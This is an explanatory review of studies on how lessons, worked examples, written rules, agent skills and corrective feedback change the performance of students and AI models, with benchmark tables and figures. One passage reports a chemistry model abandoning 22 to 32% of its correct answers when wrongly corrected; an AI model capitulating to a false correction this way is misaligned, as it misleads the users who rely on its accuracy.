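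Training in formal logic had a narrower effect. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, taught students to recognise arguments such as "If John is hungry, he has eaten too little; he has eaten too little; therefore he is hungry." The conclusion does not follow, because John could have eaten too little without being hungry. People tend to accept it anyway because it repeats words from the first statement, but they tend to reject the conclusion "therefore he is full", which is also invalid.

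Someone who reasoned perfectly would reject both versions equally often. In the second of two experiments, 130 students accepted the matching version more often than the other, by 93 percentage points before the lesson and 21 points after it. In the first experiment, 202 students had a weaker lesson, and the gap fell from 81 points to 50. Neither experiment had an untaught group, but the 72-point fall in the second is far more than practice alone is likely to produce.

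On half the problems, Ghasemi and colleagues asked the students to judge whether the conclusion was believable, regardless of its logic. Students had been more inclined to believe conclusions that matched the first statement, and the lesson did not reliably change this habit in either experiment, although they could apply the rule when told to judge logic. Participants trained by Franiatte and colleagues did change their first reactions, so whether a lesson changes habits seems to depend on the problem or on how the lesson is taught.

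### What remains weeks later

Most of these researchers tested people within an hour of the lesson. There is less evidence on lasting effects, and the best-known work concerns the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are a more reliable guide than small ones. For example, a footballer who scores in each of the first three matches will probably not keep that up all season. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people this principle using ideas such as sample and population, and the training improved their reasoning about slot machines, lotteries and athletes' performance, according to *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015).

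In a later study, Fong and Nisbett taught the principle with examples from one of two subject areas and tested people on both. Right after the lesson, people did equally well in both areas. Two weeks later, they did better in the area they had studied, so their ability to use the principle in the other area had evidently faded faster.

Aczel and colleagues ran an experiment with 154 Hungarian students. Two groups attended a three-hour session on ten common errors, and a third had no training. Each trained group heard about some of the errors, with examples and advice, and learned about the rest by comparing different-looking stories that contained the same mistake. The researchers tested nine of the errors the day before the training and again four weeks later. The students who had compared stories did better than the untrained group on a combined score for four statistical errors. The researchers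 detected no improvement on the other five errors, which included overconfidence and letting money already spent affect a decision.

The three-hour session had little measurable effect after a month, but the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. It used only one question for each error. It also had no test straight after the training, so it can't show whether the students learned and then forgot or never learned at all. When asked, 46% of the trained students said they had made some decisions differently since the session, but this is weak evidence because people may say what they think a trainer wants to hear.

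Ghasemi and colleagues cite two studies in which the benefits of debiasing training lasted several months and another in which they carried over to real-world situations. Such follow-ups need an untaught group for comparison, because the retest effect can last for years. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling collected estimates of how long that effect takes to disappear, which range from about two to thirteen years.

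### Does a higher score mean better reasoning?

Researchers disagree about what these gains mean. Psychometricians, who design and analyse psychological tests, generally hold that coaching makes people better at a particular test without changing their general reasoning ability. Schneider and Sparfeldt take this view, as do Krautter and colleagues, and both groups worry that employers and universities will overestimate applicants who have prepared. Debiasing researchers are more hopeful that a lesson can improve judgement outside the test.

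The psychometricians' best evidence comes from retesting. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling describe a 2007 study by Lievens and colleagues in which people's second scores reflected general intelligence less, and memory more, than their first scores did. People also gain more when the retest is identical to the first test, which suggests that part of what they learn is specific to the questions. This is good evidence about repetition, but a lesson that explains a method could have a different effect.

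The studies of video lessons are less clear. Schneider, Becker and colleagues gave their students an intelligence test before the video. Scores on that test correlated with matrix scores about as well in the taught groups as in the untaught ones (about 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second). Schneider and Sparfeldt found a similar pattern for number series. The lessons therefore seem to have raised most people's scores without much changing their ranking. The test could still pick out the strongest applicants if all of them watched the video, but it would be very unfair if only some did, because a lead of 1.19 standard deviations is larger than many real differences in ability.

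These correlations cannot show whether the lesson raised general ability, because the students took the intelligence test before the lesson. A direct check would be to teach some students matrix rules, give them a different kind of reasoning test, and compare their scores with those of students who had no preparation. None of the matrix or number series experiments did this. In the number series experiment, some students watched a matrix video as the irrelevant lesson before taking a different test, but every group had some preparation.

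The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Someone who learns to ask how common writers are will avoid a particular mistake without becoming more intelligent, and the same habit can help a doctor interpret a test for a rare disease. There is strong evidence that short lessons improve people's performance on the kind of problem taught. Isler and Yilmaz's results support some transfer to related problems, at least for a few minutes. The two-week results on the law of large numbers suggest that transfer weakens with time. The evidence that a few minutes of teaching can improve reasoning broadly and lastingly is much weaker, and the psychometricians' scepticism on that point is justified.

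## How much do examples, explanations and written rules improve models?

Instruction before a model's first attempt helps most when it contains information the model lacks. In a 2026 test, documents on how to do specialised work raised AI models' average success rate from 34% to 50.5%. Worked examples of mathematics problems helped earlier models, but they add little to the scores of many newer models and lower the scores of some.

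### One task in four prompts

The table shows four ways to give a model the task of restoring a word whose last few letters have been moved to the front.

| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Unscramble the word. ingmorn = |
| With examples | Unscramble the word. lyinevitab = inevitably. erflow = flower. ingmorn = |
| With explained examples | Unscramble the word. lyinevitab: moving "ly" to the end gives "inevitably". erflow: moving "er" to the end gives "flower". ingmorn: |
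| With written rules | Someone has moved letters from the end of a word to the front. Move letters from the front to the end, one at a time, until they spell an English word. ingmorn = |

The zero-shot prompt doesn't specify what kind of scrambling to undo. The examples show both the kind of scrambling and the form of the answer, so some of the gain from examples may come from a clearer question.

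### What GPT-3 gained from examples

The scrambled-letter task comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in its context, typically 10 to 100, without changing its weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tasks, and normalised gains calculated from the published scores.

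| Task | No examples | One | Many | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | 0.64 |
| Restore a word with its letters cycled | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 | 0.36 |
| Word analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 0.25 |
| General-knowledge questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 0.19 |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.00 |

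The same model did each task with and without examples, so these figures measure how much the examples helped. The largest gains were on artificial tasks that GPT-3 could hardly do without examples. Examples cannot supply the answer to a new general-knowledge question, so the 7-point gain on those questions probably came from showing the model what form the answer should take.

Brown and colleagues also tested smaller versions of GPT-3. The gap between scores with and without examples was often wider for larger models. They took this as a sign that larger models may be better at learning from their context. With examples, the largest version solved nearly all two-digit additions and subtractions, while the second-largest solved only about half. But even the largest version, when given examples, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

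### What explanations added

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) popularised examples that show the reasoning before the answer. A model given such examples tends to write out its own reasoning too, so its score can rise because it learns something from the explanations or simply because it works through the problem in writing.

One experiment in the paper tested how much the wording of the reasoning matters by having the model write only an equation before its answer. This helped with problems that take one or two steps, but not much with GSM8K, a harder set of school word problems. For those, the model seems to have needed the sentences that lead from the story to the equation.

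*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) found less benefit on tasks about text, using three sets of 250 questions. The first set asked about invented stories. For example, if Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student, who hangs out with a student? The second required facts from several paragraphs, some of them misleading, and the third asked whether one sentence followed from another. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when the examples included explanations before the answers instead of answers alone.

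| Model | Invented stories | Several paragraphs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | −10.9 | +2.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-3 | −2.4 | +5.0 | −2.9 |
| InstructGPT | +3.7 | +5.0 | −15.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | +14.9 | +4.7 | +6.5 |

Only text-davinci-002, which was also the most accurate without explanations, gained on all three. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because scores varied by several points depending on which examples were in the prompt.

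Ye and Durrett also tried putting the explanations after the answers. The model then answers before it writes any reasoning, so any gain must come from reading the explanations in the examples. With this order, text-davinci-002 still gained 9.1 points on the invented stories, but its scores on the other two tasks changed by half a point or less. It apparently learned something about the stories from the explanations themselves. On the other tasks, the benefit seems to have come from writing out its reasoning first.

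### Why examples stopped helping many newer models

Many newer models write out their reasoning without needing an example to copy. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked examples still helped such models with mathematics. The examples had raised scores mainly by getting the models to write answers in a form that popular testing software could read. The software took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models without examples often put the answer in a box and then kept writing, so some correct replies were marked wrong until the researchers corrected the scoring.

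After the correction, eight worked examples usually left the stronger models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. Weaker and older models, such as Meta's LLaMA2-7B, still improved clearly. Cheng and colleagues then replaced every word of the examples with "XXX", and in most cases the stronger models did about as well as before, which is good evidence that they were ignoring the examples. Every prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, so the examples could add little.

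Examples can also make models less accurate. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. For each question, the prompt included the most similar problems from a large collection, with high-quality solutions. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Accuracy fell less on a set of hard science questions.

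Wang and colleagues found that the models copied steps from problems that only looked similar, and failed to adapt methods that would have worked. In one problem, the model had to find ways to choose chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The example listed pairs of neighbours that could not go together. The model should have listed forbidden groups of three, but it ruled out choosing any two adjacent chairs.

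The same example can help or hurt a model, depending on how the model uses it. The harm was smaller when the model had to compare the example with the new problem, write down what carries over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example. On AIME 2025, this raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 34% with no example to 48%.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for reasoning models. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model scored 66.2% on geometry questions when given 16 worked examples and 73.1% when given 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning per question with the larger set. With its reasoning mode off, it scored only 65.8% with the same 128 examples. The accuracy of models without such a mode was unstable and often fell as the number of examples grew.

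The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose the most similar problems, and Chung and colleagues found that such a selection did worse than either the original examples or the least similar ones. The geometry gain was also measured against 16 examples rather than none, so it is not evidence that the first few examples helped.

Examples may still help when their structure is similar to that of the new problem. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested models on puzzles that required finding the best explanation for a set of observations. Eight examples as complex as the test puzzles improved scores on the harder puzzles, while simpler examples made no significant difference. An example probably has to use the same method as the new problem, and similar wording can mislead.

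### When the score without examples is misleading

The score without instruction is hard to measure in newer models because they often reason without being asked to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 models for only the final answers to the GSM8K word problems. On average, the models wrote a longer reply than the answer needed on 43.7% of the problems, and most of these replies contained reasoning.

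The researchers therefore measured the effect of five solved examples that showed only the answers in two ways. When they just asked for the answer, the examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points. When they began the answer for the model and stopped the model after 16 tokens (pieces of words), leaving it no room to reason with or without examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points.

The models had copied the short answers in the examples, and the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples taught them a little about the problems but stopped most of them from reasoning. Someone deciding whether to put examples in a prompt needs the first figure, but the second is closer to what the models learned. The choice of figure also affects comparisons between models, reversing which one gained more from the examples in 181 of 406 pairs.

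### Few examples, many examples and rules

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned learner models on a stronger model's solutions, and the learners did better if they could also ask the stronger model a question about each solution. In most of their other experiments, the researchers put the instruction in the prompt.

In the best-known finding, four small models improved with the first few mathematics examples and then got worse as Hu and colleagues added more. Two models built for very long prompts could handle more examples, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 900. Hu and colleagues conclude that language models learn well from a few examples but not from many. Chung and colleagues' results suggest a narrower conclusion, because their reasoning models kept improving up to 128 examples, while the models Hu and colleagues tested with many examples were not reasoning models.

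To study learning from concepts, researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models written hints about logic and planning tasks. On one set of logic puzzles, the hints raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights from 36% to 42%, and that of a model with 72 billion weights from 54% to 57%. But in competitive games such as checkers, a description of the rules and strategies helped most of the larger models and made the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, play worse. Records of earlier games had a similar effect, cutting the smallest model's win rate at checkers from 30% to 11% but raising a larger model's win rate at the board game Stratego from 60% to 80%. Each result came from only 20 matches, so the Stratego gain amounts to four more wins.

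Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called LearnArena from those experiments, but unlike them, it does not measure gains. A model plays eight games against a fixed opponent, with a summary of the rules, advice from the opponent and records of earlier games. OpenAI's GPT-4o won about three quarters of its matches, the best result of ten models. But no model plays without the instruction, so GPT-4o may have learned the most or may have been the best player to begin with.

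### Rules that no model has seen

A better test of written instruction uses rules that the model cannot have learned in training. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench for this purpose. It has 500 contexts, each containing new information such as the legal system of an invented country, the syntax of a new programming language or the manual for a fictional product. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this information and 31,607 yes-or-no criteria for marking them, about 17 per task.

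A model solves a task only if its answer meets every criterion. In one task, a user of a fictional drone service asks for an urgent delivery of dangerous goods and demands a command that skips the safety checks, but the manual contains no such command. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace and the details of the delivery. The answer scored zero because it met only two of the four criteria.

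This scoring understates the average quality of the answers. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria, independently of the others, it would solve 0.92¹⁷ ≈ 24% of tasks. Real errors are likely to cluster in harder tasks, so a model that solves 24% may meet fewer than 92% of all criteria. The strict rule makes sense for a legal or safety procedure, where one missing step can ruin the result, but it hides partial learning.

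In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of tasks, the most of ten models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. The models did worst, averaging 11.8%, when they had to work out a rule from data instead of applying one written in the context. GPT-5.1 ignored part of the context in 55% of its failures and misused the context in 62%, with many answers doing both. Newer models may do considerably better.

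CL-bench normally reports a model's score after instruction, not its gain. But when Dou and colleagues ran the tasks without the contexts, the success rate was below 1%, so the score is close to a raw gain. The instruction is rather long, though. The average input is about 10,400 tokens, which would take a person roughly half an hour to read.

*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better on CL-bench if they study the context first. In its system, Ctx2Skill, one copy of a model writes practice questions and marking criteria from the context, another answers the questions, and a third marks the answers. Other copies look for patterns in the failures and turn them into notes. The practice questions become harder with each round, which can fill the notes with advice for unusual cases. The system therefore retests each version of the notes on some of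 the hardest and easiest questions from all the rounds and keeps the best version.

Adding the notes to a prompt that already contained the context raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 11.1% to 16.5%, GPT-5.1's from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4%. These gains are modest, eliminating 4 to 6% of the original failures, and they require many rounds of work before the first real question. But they show that the models had missed information in the context that they could use once another copy of the model had pointed it out.

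### Documents that teach a skill

Companies now often use "skills" to teach AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a kind of work, sometimes with examples or ready-made programs. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks in areas including finance, science and cybersecurity. Most of the tasks would take human specialists more than an hour.

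Li and colleagues ran each task with and without human-written skills, using 18 combinations of model and harness. The skills had to cover a type of problem and could not contain the answer to a particular task. They raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a normalised gain of 0.26 on Hake's measure. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

For three combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills before starting. The table shows how each kind of skill changed the success rate, in points.

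| Model and harness | Without skills | Human-written skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The self-written skills did harm because some contained confidently stated mistakes, the models didn't read others when solving the task, and writing them took effort away from the task. Ctx2Skill's model-written notes did help, but its models had a document to draw on and tested their notes before using them. In SkillsBench, the models had to write down what they already knew, so the skills couldn't teach them a procedure they didn't know.

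In an earlier version of SkillsBench, models lost much less from using self-written skills, an average of 1.3 points according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills. The two figures are hard to compare because the models and some of the tasks differed between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that 79 of the 87 current tasks were also in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 had new instructions or skills.

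The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much human-written skills help on a typical task, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Some of the gain may also have little to do with learning, because the most helpful skills often included working programs that the agent could simply run. The study also didn't compare skills with irrelevant documents of the same length, though such documents seem unlikely to have produced gains this large.

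Tasks with short or standard-length skills gained 19 to 21.5 points, while those with the most comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. The tasks also differed in other ways, so length may not be the whole cause, but people likewise did better on the matrix puzzles after learning two rules than after learning four. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because they prescribed a complicated method when the agent's own simpler approach would have worked.

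The harness also affected how much a model gained. The same skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by 18.2 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, but by 11.1 points in OpenHands, another harness. In everyday use, an agent may also have to find the right skill among thousands. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Agents did substantially worse when they had to decide which skills to read, and worse still when the useful skills were mixed with irrelevant ones.

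## How much do models improve when someone corrects them?

A model can score tens of percentage points higher when it gets a correction and another attempt. In the best-controlled comparison, though, about half of that gain came from the extra attempts alone. Models also fail to use much of the good advice they get, although developers can train them to use more of it.

Models' ability to use written feedback is recent, and only the largest GPT-3 models had it to any useful degree. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) gave models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three particular ones. The smallest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 1.2% of the time, a version with 6.7 billion weights 8.2%, and the largest, with 175 billion, 38.5%.

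### Ten rounds with a well-informed teacher

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much newer models improve under nearly ideal conditions. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the correct answer (and a full solution, where one exists) and explains the mistake without revealing the answer. Software masks the answer if it appears in the explanation. The solver then tries again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt.

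The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them a reasoning model. The researchers scored them by the share of questions solved so far, which can't fall because the loop stops at the first correct answer. Outside such an experiment, a person may wrongly "correct" a right answer. A chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) abandoned 22 to 32% of its correct answers when wrongly corrected.

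Detailed feedback helped much more than just saying that an answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, and 46.7% when told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 96.5% with explanations and 85.9% without.

The 85.9% is surprisingly low because GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that crossed off each rejected option would get every question right by the fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions the models often kept choosing the same one or two options, even after repeated messages that these were wrong.

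To judge how much feedback went unused, the researchers calculated a target accuracy, the score a solver would get if it made full use of the feedback. The target is below 100% because some of the feedback was wrong or vague. To set the target, the researchers had another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, decide whether the feedback or the solver was at fault for each error that remained after the last round. Presumably the target counts the errors blamed on the solver as correct answers. If a solver finished at 70% and was at fault for 80% of its remaining errors, its target would then be 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 94%.

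Every solver levelled off below its target, usually after two to four rounds of rapid improvement. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25% below their targets on AIME (roughly five to seven problems) and 3 to 8% below them on GPQA. Both Claude models learned to multiply five-digit numbers almost perfectly. But no solver got more than 20% right on multiplying numbers written in base 16, although the feedback was also worse on this task.

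o4-mini attributed 63 to 100% of the remaining errors to the solver, depending on the task and the model. Two human annotators agreed with 96% of its decisions in a sample. However, one of the paper's examples of a solver resisting feedback is doubtful. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answered wheat and kept that answer after a hint to consider another cereal. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so the model may have been right and the answer key wrong.

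Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the shortfall:

- **Overconfidence.** The probability that a model gave to the words of its first answer did not predict how much it improved.
- **Familiar subjects.** Models were not consistently more stubborn about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages, which probably appeared more often in their training data.
- **Longer problems.** Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
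- **Unusually hard questions.** The three Llama models mostly got stuck on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved, only two defeated all three.

None of these accounted for it. Preventing the solver from repeating answers helped more. In each round, the researchers had it generate 25 answers, removed any it had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. Scores rose even though the advice was no better, so part of the problem seems to be that models return to answers they should have ruled out. However, no model reached the target.

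### How much comes from trying again

*Feedback Friction* had no control group that tried again without feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) included one. It used 13 models with downloadable weights, from Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families, and paired each model as a student with each as a teacher. Students had up to ten attempts. In the control condition, they were told only to revise and correct their previous solution.

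The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, between the first attempt and the tenth. The last column uses whichever teacher worked best for each student.

| Task | Retrying only | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming contests | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
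| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind coloured grids) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced between 43% and 56% of the gain with the best teacher. This share could be too low, because choosing the best teacher after seeing the results makes feedback look somewhat better than it would in practice. It could also be too high, because the control group was told to produce a "corrected" solution, which implies that the last one was wrong, so it received a little feedback too. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) examined why answers changed from wrong to right and attributed a similar share of those changes, 47.7%, to the feedback.

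Experiments without such a control are hard to interpret. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models revised their programs using error messages and details of failed tests. All four improved, and the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, improved most. But the researchers had chosen the 32 problems that models failed most often. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, and a second attempt would have fixed them without feedback.

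The control also changes how individual models compare. Cupiał and colleagues point out that a model's first score poorly predicts how much it improves. On the programming problems, GPT-OSS-120B started at 68.3% and gained about 13 points on average across teachers, while Gemma 4 31B started at 57.5% and gained 34. The researchers take this as evidence that Gemma is better at using feedback, but most of its lead on this task came from the extra attempts. Gemma gained 27 points from retrying alone, and GPT-OSS gained 9. With its best teacher, each model gained only about 8 points more than it did from retrying alone.

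Gains depended far more on the student than on the teacher. Differences between students explained 80 to 96% of the variation in gains across student-teacher pairs, while differences between teachers explained 1 to 13%. This is partly because the students ranged widely in ability, and included a Llama model with one billion weights that could solve almost nothing. For a given student, the best teacher still led to a final score 9 to 16 points higher than the worst. In about a third of comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the teacher that solved fewer problems itself got better results.

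Teachers in the main experiment did not see the solutions. When Gemma teachers could see the answers to the language puzzles, their students' final accuracy rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. Seeing the answers made little difference in mathematics, and seeing a reference solution made almost none in programming, where teachers already saw the results of running the code. Extra information seems to help mainly when the teacher could not otherwise have found the mistake.

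The first correction helps a model the most. Depending on the task, 31 to 58% of the total gain came on the second attempt, and 71 to 87% came within the first five attempts.

### Training a model to use feedback

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) treat learning from feedback as a skill that developers can train directly. They first tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models with a teacher that could see the solution. The tasks were ARC-AGI, programming contests, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (a collection of hard reasoning problems) and HardMath2 (applied mathematics problems from a graduate course).

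All four models improved over several rounds but left many problems unsolved. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout, even on HardMath2, where their first attempts were almost equally accurate. The researchers did not report how these two models did with extra attempts but no hints, so GPT-5 may have been better at using either the hints or the extra attempts. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may have less room to improve.

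A teacher that knows the solution could give it away, so Klissarov and colleagues searched the teacher's messages for the answer and had another model judge whether each message revealed it. These checks flagged about 0.3% of cases, far too few to explain the differences between models. A hint can still narrow down the possible answers without stating the right one, as a human tutor's hints do.

The training method needs only problems whose answers a program can check. It works as follows:

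1. The student model attempts a problem.
2. If the answer is right, the student earns a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher gives a hint. The teacher can be a copy of the same model, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution or the results of hidden tests.
4. The student tries again with the hint in its context. If it has not succeeded by the last permitted round, it earns nothing.
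5. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the kinds of replies that led to a reward more likely.

Changing the student's weights makes it better at learning from hints in its context. Ordinary single-attempt training rewards only the first answer, so the model gets no practice using hints.

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on mathematics problems. With a teacher's help, it then nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. Training on single attempts improved Flash only slightly.

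One HardMath2 problem shows the change in behaviour. The task is to find how the solution of an equation behaves at large distances. Both the trained and untrained models first assumed that the solution shrinks to zero, and the teacher told each that this was the mistake. The trained model then tried a solution that approaches some other value and, after a second hint, found the right one. The untrained model submitted the same formula three times, the last time without any reasoning.

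The training covered only mathematics, but it also helped with other subjects. The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved with a teacher's help before and after the training.

| Task | Before training | After training on single attempts | After training with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming contests | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

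The average gain was 7 points, but two thirds of it came from the language puzzles. The effect on the other two tasks was small.

On ten further tasks without a teacher, the model gained nearly 5 points on average and improved on eight. Its success rate rose from 75% to 87.5% at solving mazes and from 53% to 72% at sorting words into hidden groups, but fell from 21.3% to 18.7% at editing code. Since nobody explained anything in these tasks, the training had apparently made the model more willing to change course in general, which is useful but broader than learning from an explanation.

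Another experiment by Klissarov and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a model to predict the teacher's comments, then had it criticise its own attempts without seeing the solutions. It did better than a model with an informed teacher. A model that can find its own mistakes may gain less when someone else points them out, so training could raise its final score while lowering its measured gain from teaching.

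In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), Cook, Antognini and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to ask for feedback as well as use it. Training on mathematics made the models better at using feedback in programming, and vice versa. The models also improved at tasks where essential information emerges only during the conversation, even though every training problem had included all the necessary information from the start.

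### Corrections from users

The teachers in these experiments were models that wrote careful explanations, but users are more likely to type "that's backward" or "nope". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such remarks help. They had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise flawed answers with feedback and, as a control, without it.

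Some of the feedback came from 1,000 real conversations. The rest came from an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash also planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions and wrote casual messages that corrected them. One kind of error was to remove the condition from a command that deletes inactive accounts from a database, so that the command would delete every account. The table gives the percentage of flaws that each model fixed and the normalised gain, g, calculated from the published percentages.

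| Source of the flaws | Model | Without feedback | With feedback | Raw gain | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Large | 70 | 89 | 19 | 0.63 |
| Real conversations | Small | 26 | 53 | 27 | 0.36 |
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3 | 95.6 | 9.3 | 0.68 |
| Planted errors | Small | 49.2 | 80.8 | 31.6 | 0.62 |

In the real conversations, the small model has the larger raw gain, 27 points against the large model's 19. But the small model left 74% of the flaws unfixed without help, and feedback fixed 27 / 74 = 0.36 of those. The large model left only 30%, and feedback fixed 19 / 30 = 0.63 of them. A correction therefore does more good with the small model, as measured by raw gain, but the large model is more likely to act on a correction it needs, as measured by g.

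With planted errors, the two values of g are almost the same. (The paper also gives a second pair of figures for the small model, 42.7% and 77.9%, but these give a g of 0.61.) The measurements are also much more reliable for planted errors than for real conversations. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision fixed the flaw, and the researchers compared a sample of its verdicts with those of human annotators. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations, where a user's complaint often does not make clear what a correct answer would be. The evidence that the large model makes better use of feedback is therefore weak, while the small model's larger raw gain appears in both settings.

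Even very short remarks helped. When errors were planted, messages that gave the correction raised the small model's success rate by 31.6 points, messages that only identified the problem raised it by 16.7, and messages such as "wrong" raised it by 10.3. The large model also got about a third of the benefit of being given the correction when it was told only that something was wrong.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also explain why some earlier research found that user feedback helped little. Researchers often ask a model to choose the better of two revisions. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the large model's planted error, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision just 54.6% of the time. Revisions made without feedback contained more improvements in style, which seem to have influenced its choices. Such comparisons can hide a real gain, so it is safer to check whether the particular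 flaw is gone.

### Learners that ask questions

Learners can also seek information before anyone corrects them. In *INTERACT* (Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), student models asked a teacher model about song lyrics, news articles, film plots, academic papers and images that were too recent to be in the models' training data. Only the teacher could see the material. The students asked up to five questions and took a nine-question quiz, with or without a written lesson beforehand.

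Five questions raised GPT-4o-mini's average score on the text material from 47.9% to 73.7%. The written lesson alone raised it more, to 78.8%, and five questions after the lesson added only 2.4 points. The other student models followed the same pattern, gaining 12 to 26 points from questions without a lesson and 1.6 to 2.8 points with one. GPT-4o-mini still had room to improve, since it scored 90% when it could see the material. But the students could not see the quiz in advance, so they had to guess which details would matter.

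In a study by Kendapadi and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion weights that was given no lesson averaged 60.6% after its own conversations with a teacher and 61.5% after reading those of a larger Llama model. The benefit seems to have come from the information in the teacher's answers, regardless of who asked the questions. These results are evidence against the study's conclusion that reading someone else's conversation cannot replace asking one's own questions.

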